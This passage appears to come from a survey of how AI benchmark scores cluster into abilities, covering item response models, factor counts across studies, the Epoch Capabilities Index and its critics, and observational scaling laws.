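Because benchmark labels describe the leftover relations so poorly, a natural next step is to ignore the labels. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) does this with multidimensional item response theory, which estimates several abilities for each model and how strongly each question depends on each ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's earlier method, which used a single ability.

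Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. The fit used no information about what the benchmarks were meant to measure, but it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. The six reasoning benchmarks' correlations with the reasoning dimension range from 0.67 for MuSR to 0.97 for MMLU-Pro. Six of the safety benchmarks, which test harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), have correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension, ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary.

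Some benchmarks measure something different from what their label suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning. A single benchmark can also contain items that measure different things. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, and results on these depend more on reasoning than on safety.

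Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, so they are not an accident of one fitting run. They may still depend on which models and benchmarks were included, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and 100 is a small number for estimating the properties of 34,000 questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Having few models is a bigger concern for the Humanity's Last Exam matrix, which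 has only 19.

BenchMIRT's results on shorter tests are close to what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. When Ai2 kept only the most informative tenth of the questions, the models' estimated strengths usually stayed close to those from the full set. The 16 benchmarks average about 2,100 questions each, and if questions correlate at 0.1, cutting 2,100 to 210 at random lowers reliability only from 0.996 to 0.96. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues similarly predicted the performance of 192 models from 1 to 3% of more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

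Individual answers are much harder to predict than totals. BenchMIRT, which takes into account a model's abilities and a question's demands, correctly predicted whether a model would get a held-back question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed the model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole. The plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on held-back questions.

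## How many dimensions studies find in benchmark scores

Hardy and colleagues tested structures they had specified in advance, with one ability for each benchmark. Most other researchers use exploratory factor analysis, in which the correlations between tests determine the number of factors. These studies find between one and eight factors. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in methods and choice of tests, and the scores themselves are more alike than the factor counts suggest.

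### Three factors, then one, then eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts ordinary text). The factors explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51.

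The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70. However, a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples also produced three factors. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scores above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores across all 29 models.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance in scores across 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 22 subtests. Nineteen of the subtests were parts of one exam, MMLU. A single factor also explained 85% of the variance among another 88 models on ten language tests.

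For the journal article that followed, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They chose 12 tests, with more mathematics than before. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single factor fitted badly, so they used a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, less than in the earlier paper.

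Later papers quote both 85% and 66% for this work. Both are correct, but they come from different analyses. A simple formula shows where the gap comes from. If n tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component explains at least

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. For the preprint, with 22 tests and an average correlation of 0.84, this is 85%. For the article, with 12 tests and 0.73, it is 75%. So the new tests and models account for about ten points of the drop. The rest comes from the method, because the 66% leaves out variance that belongs to single tests or to the knowledge and reading factor.

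Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. The factors changed little when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random or left out any one task. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged, and with nine or ten, redundant factors appeared, though the researchers do not claim that eight is the one correct number. A stable factor can still matter little. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task.

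Studies of more recent models mostly find one large factor again. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor, which explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found one factor across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, with the first component explaining 79% of the variance. Both studies took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

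| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules and judgement | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of competing models | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
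| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Epoch AI did not count factors, but its correlations suggest that maths, coding and reasoning are not largely separate skills. If they were, benchmarks from different fields should correlate much less than benchmarks from the same field, but the medians are fairly close, at 0.68 for different fields and 0.79 for the same field. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures, but its newsletter confirms that the higher one is for the same field.) The fields are rough, since Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the medians are more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

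### One list of eigenvalues, five answers

Every principal component has an eigenvalue, which is its variance when each benchmark has a variance of 1. In the invented table of three benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 2.37. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, so their average is 1. Suppose that ten benchmarks give these:

5.8, 1.3, 1.05, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below that explains less variance than a single benchmark does. Here it keeps three. But even unrelated benchmarks produce some eigenvalues above 1, because their true eigenvalues are all 1 and in any finite sample some come out higher and others lower.

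Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and calculates their eigenvalues. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position. With 100 models and ten benchmarks, the limits are about 1.7 for the first eigenvalue and 1.5 for the second, so only the eigenvalue of 5.8 passes. With 1,000 models, sampling noise is lower and the limits fall to about 1.2 for the first two and 1.1 for the third, so the eigenvalue of 1.3 passes as well.

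With a variance threshold, researchers add factors until they explain a chosen share of the total variance. The first three factors in the list explain 81.5%, the first four 87.5% and the first five 91.5%.

| Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, 100 models | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, 1,000 models | 2 |
| Kaiser rule | 3 |
| At least 85% of variance | 4 |
| At least 90% of variance | 5 |

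When the first factor is strong enough, some rules for choosing the number of factors can agree. Zhu's first two eigenvalues are 9.53 and 0.91, against limits of 1.79 and 1.57 from random data, so the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor. But the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, selects four.

Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and an 85% threshold. Both tend to keep many factors. A table of random numbers for 44 tasks and 60 models would have more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so the Kaiser rule does little to screen out noise here.

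Parallel analysis doesn't always support a single factor either. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), it allows up to three factors, the first of which explains almost 70% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies it to scores from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and keeps five factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statistical models with 1 to 12 dimensions and selects four.

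### How rotation can hide a general factor

After choosing the number of factors, analysts usually rotate them, turning the axes to make the loadings easier to interpret. Rotation doesn't change the fit, but it can greatly change how important each factor appears.

If two maths tests and two language tests correlate at 0.8 within each subject and 0.6 across subjects, the first component gives all four tests equal weight and explains 75% of the variance. The second separates maths from language and explains 15%. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees produces a maths factor, on which the maths tests load at 0.89 and the language tests at 0.34, and a language factor with those loadings reversed. Each explains 45% of the variance, so the total is still 90%, but the result is now two equally important skills instead of a dominant general dimension and a small contrast.

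Varimax, the rotation Maimon and colleagues used, turns the axes in this way and keeps the factors uncorrelated. Zhu and Ilić both warn that it hides a general factor. Oblique rotations, such as the one Burnell and colleagues chose, let the factors correlate, so a general factor can still show up in those correlations. But the share of variance each rotated factor explains gives little idea of how large the general factor is. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the average correlation across 27 tasks is 0.56, so by the formula above, the unrotated first component explains at least 58% of the variance. The three factors they report and the one factor Ilić reports are therefore partly different descriptions of a similar pattern.

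### How the tests and models change the count

A skill appears as a separate factor only when several benchmarks measure it. If nine text benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.6, and one vision benchmark correlates with each of them at 0.3, the second eigenvalue is 0.84. This is below the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1, so the rule keeps one factor. Now suppose there are three more vision benchmarks, which correlate at 0.8 with each other and with the first one, and at 0.3 with the text benchmarks. The second eigenvalue rises to 2.44, and a vision factor appears even though the models have not changed.

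Current batteries contain few such tests. Zhu left out the only benchmark that used images because too few models had a score on it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic measure of human reasoning. The models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that another factor could be needed to explain scores on a battery with more visual puzzles.

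Test format can also create factors. In Maimon and colleagues' data, classification tasks load mostly on three of the eight factors, and tasks that require written answers load mostly on three others. A language model graded the written answers, so some of this split may reflect the format or the grader rather than different skills.

Testing models with a narrower range of ability shrinks the first factor and makes smaller ones stand out more. For example, if two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 purely because of general ability, halving the spread in ability among the models lowers the correlation to 0.37. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other benchmarks.

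Studies differ in how they handle missing scores. Burnell and colleagues kept only models with fewer than three missing tasks, and Zhu's analysis uses the 96 of 421 configurations that have all 12 scores. The resulting tables are complete or nearly complete but unrepresentative, since testers may run new and expensive benchmarks mainly on prominent models. Epoch AI instead calculates each correlation from whichever models the two benchmarks share, so its correlations may be inconsistent with each other. If benchmark A correlates with B at 0.9 and B with C at 0.9, A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more when all three figures come from the same models. When the figures come from different models, A and C can correlate at 0.5, and a principal component analysis of the three would produce a component with negative variance, which is meaningless.

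Tests that are too easy or too hard can split one ability into two factors. Suppose equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models take five easy tests and five hard ones. On the easy tests, the weak models score 50% and the rest reach a ceiling of 95%. On the hard tests, the strong models score 50% and the rest score 5%. The easy tests correlate perfectly with one another, as do the hard ones, but an easy test and a hard test correlate at only 0.5. The nonzero eigenvalues are 7.5 and 2.5, so the Kaiser rule keeps two factors, which a researcher might name "basic skills" and "advanced reasoning" even though the models differ in only one ability. Using ranks instead of scores gives the same result, because models at the ceiling or the floor are tied.

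A similar effect probably influences the eight-factor solution. Maimon and colleagues observe that easy tasks, on which most models do well, group together on the factor for general language understanding, while harder tasks form separate factors. For example, a simple legal task and a harder one can end up on different factors.

Near-duplicate models are a particular problem for parallel analysis. If each of the 100 models behind the invented list of eigenvalues were entered ten times, the correlations and eigenvalues would stay the same, but the analysis would treat the entries as 1,000 independent models, lower its limits and keep a second factor. Hardy and colleagues caution that the many modified copies and blends on the Open LLM Leaderboard also bias the estimated structure towards the model families with the most entries.

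Near-duplicate models affect some results more than others. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates do not explain their strong general factor. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu cut the data from 96 configurations to one entry for each of 89 base models. Removing seven entries changed this share by about 16 percentage points, so it is not a precise estimate of how dominant the general factor is.

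### What holds across the studies

Studies find a large first dimension in both old and new models, and with both narrow and broad sets of tests. It explains at least 58% of the total variance in Burnell and colleagues' data, between 70 and 80% in several recent collections, and 85% in Ilić's preprint. If Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks had been unrelated, each dimension would have explained about 4%. Ilić also split random selections of 20 subtests into two sets of ten and estimated the general factor separately from each. Over 100 splits, the two estimates correlated at 0.99 on average. This shows that the factor hardly depends on which parts of MMLU a model takes, but it is weaker evidence about very different kinds of task, because nearly all the subtests came from MMLU.

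The smaller factors differ between studies. Burnell and colleagues found that GSM8K (school maths problems), BBQ (social bias) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) all load strongly on reasoning. Maimon and colleagues put BBQ under entailment and bias, put a version of TruthfulQA with written answers under instruction following, and split GSM8K mainly between specialist knowledge and precision. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, loads on comprehension in Burnell and colleagues' study and on general language understanding in Maimon and colleagues'. Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, but its scores correlated at 0.95 with those of Winogrande, which they had classed as reading. These names describe tests that happened to group together in one data set, and are weak evidence of separate abilities inside the models.

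The smaller dimensions can still help predict scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation*, parallel analysis suggested three dimensions, but predictions were sometimes best with two and sometimes with more than three. Zhu found that three factors predicted left-out benchmarks slightly better than a single average did, at least with linear methods, even though parallel analysis had kept only one. The best number of dimensions therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to summarise the models or to predict their scores.

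## Building one capability scale from many benchmarks

Few benchmarks can usefully compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the tests that suited the older model are too easy for the newer one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts both on one scale by linking many benchmarks that each cover part of the capability range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI applies to results it keeps updating.

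### From capability to expected score

The method uses the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α (the counterpart of an item's discrimination), the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

For a model with a capability of 1.0 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 2, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 73%. On the same benchmark, capabilities of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 give expected scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal steps in capability add 23, 15 and then 7 points.

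The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can distinguish. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model's ECI must rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. WeirdML is therefore useful over a wider range of models, but it separates models near its difficulty level less sharply than ARC-AGI does.

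### Linking tests from different years

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models connect them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2 and the old one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
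|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 1 |
| C | not tested | 50% | 2 |

B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it at 1 on the scale. It scores 12% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2, one unit above B. C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so C is also at 2, two units above A.

Here the slopes were given, but a new benchmark normally has an unknown slope as well as an unknown difficulty, so placing it takes at least two models of known capability. In practice, Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together, choosing those that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They dropped models with three or fewer scores to ensure enough overlap.

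An error in one score shifts the later estimates in the chain. If B had scored 93% on the old benchmark instead of 88%, its capability would be 1.29, and the new benchmark and model C would both move up by 0.29. A five-point error near 50% would have moved them by only 0.10. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this difference with a simplified model of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The margin is wider at 95% because the curve is about a fifth as steep there as at 50%.

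Old benchmarks still help to place old models. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K and MMLU in the data, but leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them. Almost every model does badly on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests.

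### Zero, units and uncertainty

The predicted score depends only on α(C − D), so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

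Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which Barry (2026) introduces in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for each model and gives each benchmark its own noise level. Epoch AI publishes the average of each range with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval, because every other model's uncertainty is relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

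Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The change also lets them estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. They give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

### Current readings

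Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on its release in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. On a benchmark where a model's expected score is 50%, five more ECI points would raise that score to about 74% if the benchmark's slope is 0.21 and to about 60% if it is 0.08.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but is a single data point. Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That converts to 13 or 16 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

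### Indexes with weights set by hand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25% of the index. Individual evaluations count for between 5% and 15%. GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long documents, has the lowest weight, and tests such as FrontierCode, in which models make changes to open-source software, have the highest.

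Ten more percentage points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to this index whether the model started at 45% or 85%. In the ECI formula, by contrast, going from 85% to 95% takes three times as large a gain in capability as going from 45% to 55%. The hand-set weights make it easy to see what the index rewards. For example, 5% of the total rewards models for not guessing when they don't know an answer. But an average of this kind needs every model's score on every test and has no built-in way to compare models when the tests change.

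METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a statistical model rather than hand-set weights to produce an index called MCI. The index accompanies METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

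### Whether equal intervals mean equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Some consequential claims depend on this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends partly on whether overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research. METR investigated the acceleration from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI also roughly doubled. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October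 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method, describes a data set of about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect this data set to Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic's index values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

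In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has meaningful intervals. In the ECI, the intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. If we relabel them 1, 2 and 4 and stretch every benchmark's curve to match, all the predicted scores stay the same, but the second gain is now twice the first. Only the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve rules out this relabeling. That assumption implies that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data just as well.

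Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would give much the same broad picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks looks similar. But this similarity is only limited evidence that the index measures the speed of progress correctly, because ranks rise faster whenever companies release more models, even if capability grows no faster.

Lewis's greater worry is that benchmarks and models develop together. Designers build tests that separate the models of their day, so a change in the spread of difficulty within new benchmarks could look like a change in the models. The formula can distinguish the two only if its assumed curve is right. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They note that time horizons also began doubling faster in 2024, every four months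 instead of every seven. Lewis replies that both measures may share the same artefact. In simulations with no acceleration, the method for finding accelerations still reported one 38% of the time on average.

One possible reply is to tie the scale to something outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues matched their capability estimates to METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026) finds that the difficulty of individual tasks from several benchmarks, as measured for models, also rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete them.

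*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that this line bends. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that equal steps on one scale are not always equal steps on the other, but it doesn't establish which scale has the right units, because Fithian's measure of difficulty also comes from models' results.

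Even a perfectly straight line would not settle which units to use. The ECI rises steadily while time horizons grow exponentially, and Lewis regards the two as essentially the same graph with different axes. If hours were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The choice of units does not affect which of two models ranks higher when their scores clearly differ, but it does affect whether progress has doubled, so a claim of doubling should specify the scale.

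### How the choice of benchmarks affects the index

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version of the ECI that combined 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say their own set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that the method treats each benchmark as one unit however many questions it has, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information. Fitting the method to results on individual questions would avoid this, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

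Some scores come from the models' developers, who may report only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

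Capability estimates also depend on how extreme scores are handled. The Bayesian method can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. A model's other scores will reduce the effect, but a perfect score provides no evidence about which of the two figures is better.

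### Four axes and human test-takers

Ho and colleagues assume a single dimension of capability for simplicity, but accept that real models have several kinds of skill. Their predictions explain an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general index of 160.

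A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a Bayesian version with four abilities per test-taker and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. As in the bifactor model, the expected score depends on a weighted sum of the abilities minus a difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The expected score never falls below what guessing would give, such as 25% for questions with four options.

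The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists in summer 2026 |
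| Legacy question answering | Older, largely saturated tests | Untested, as the scores come from older models |

The science-axis result may reflect broad recall more than research skill. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, but this does not clearly show that models alone need four dimensions. The comparison also included people and the puzzles they find easy, which a single axis was bound to fit badly. The data are also sparse, with 6% of the cells filled and about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes.

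To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

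## Predicting one benchmark score from others

If a single number captures most of the difference between models, testers should be able to run a few benchmarks on a new model and predict its scores on the rest. These predictions are more accurate when the benchmarks correlate more strongly. At Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, knowing a model's score on one benchmark reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by only about a third, to √(1 − 0.73²), or 68%, of what it would be without that score.

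Adding more benchmarks improves the prediction only up to a point. If every pair correlated at 0.73 because of a general factor alone, even an unlimited number of benchmarks would leave √(1 − 0.73), or 52%, of the error, because the rest of the score would be specific to the target benchmark. A method would have to use smaller factors as well to cut the error by much more than half.

### Observational scaling laws

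A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance improves with its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Scaling laws work best within one model family, but a family usually has only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable forecast. Pooling several families gives more data, but compute then predicts performance poorly, because some developers get much better models than others from the same amount. Another common predictor is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear law based on loss in only 39% of cases.

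*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method for estimating models' capabilities from published benchmark scores. The method is called "observational" because researchers don't have to train any models themselves. It assumes that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

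The method has three equations. With three capabilities, s₁, s₂ and s₃, a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, measured from the benchmark's average, is a weighted sum:

benchmark score = γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃

Each benchmark has its own weights, which are the same for all models. Within a family, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

s = θ · log C + ν

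Here θ and ν differ from family to family, and a more efficient family gains more capability from the same increase in compute. Finally, the score on a new task, y, is a logistic function of the capabilities:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)))

This is much like the ECI formula, but with three capabilities instead of one. Substituting the second equation into the third gives an ordinary scaling law for each family, in which the score rises along an S-shaped curve as compute grows.

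### How well the equations fit

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) from 21 families and estimated their capabilities from eight benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, common sense, school maths, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first principal component explains nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explain about 97%. If the eight benchmarks were unrelated and had equal variance, these figures would be 12.5% and 37.5%. Ruan and colleagues did not standardise the scores, so benchmarks with a wider spread of results count for more, and the percentages are not directly comparable with those from standardised tables.

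Within families that use a consistent training recipe, the first component rises with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is weak evidence for a small family such as Llama 2, which has only three sizes, because three pairs of unrelated numbers would reach an R² of 0.9 about one time in five. The pattern is more convincing because it also appears in families as different as BLOOM, a multilingual family with five sizes, and StarCoder, which specialises in code. The second and third components also rise with compute, but less regularly.

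To predict a new task, the researchers took four steps:

1. They filled in the few missing scores, less than 1% of the total. They started from each benchmark's average and repeatedly replaced the guesses with the values that the first component predicted, until the guesses stopped changing.
2. They ran a principal component analysis and kept the first three components as the capabilities.
3. They fitted the logistic equation to the models whose scores on the new task they wanted to learn from.
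4. They converted each model's result into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well.

Only the fourth step uses compute, so the method can also predict scores for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret.

For a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word, the fitted formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = 2.00 · log₁₀ C − 6.11

where C is Llama 2 compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 used 84 units, which gives a predicted score of 9%. Ten times as much compute, the amount behind the 70-billion-parameter version, gives 44%, and a hundred times as much gives 85%. Someone who had tested only a few small models and one large one could easily mistake this smooth curve for a sudden jump.

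### Tests on stronger models

Such apparent jumps matter because some researchers believe large models have "emergent" abilities, which appear abruptly and can't be predicted from small models. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with this reputation: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted the equations to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of the other 30. Many of the 47 were already nearly perfect at arithmetic, so for the last two tasks the researchers lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that compute and removed the school maths benchmark from the inputs.

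On all four tasks, the mean squared error for the stronger models was much lower than with predictions from compute alone. The researchers also tried a range of cut-offs, and in 7 of 8 set-ups, predictions from three components had a much lower overall error than predictions from compute. On an additional task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the curve did not match the actual trend exactly.

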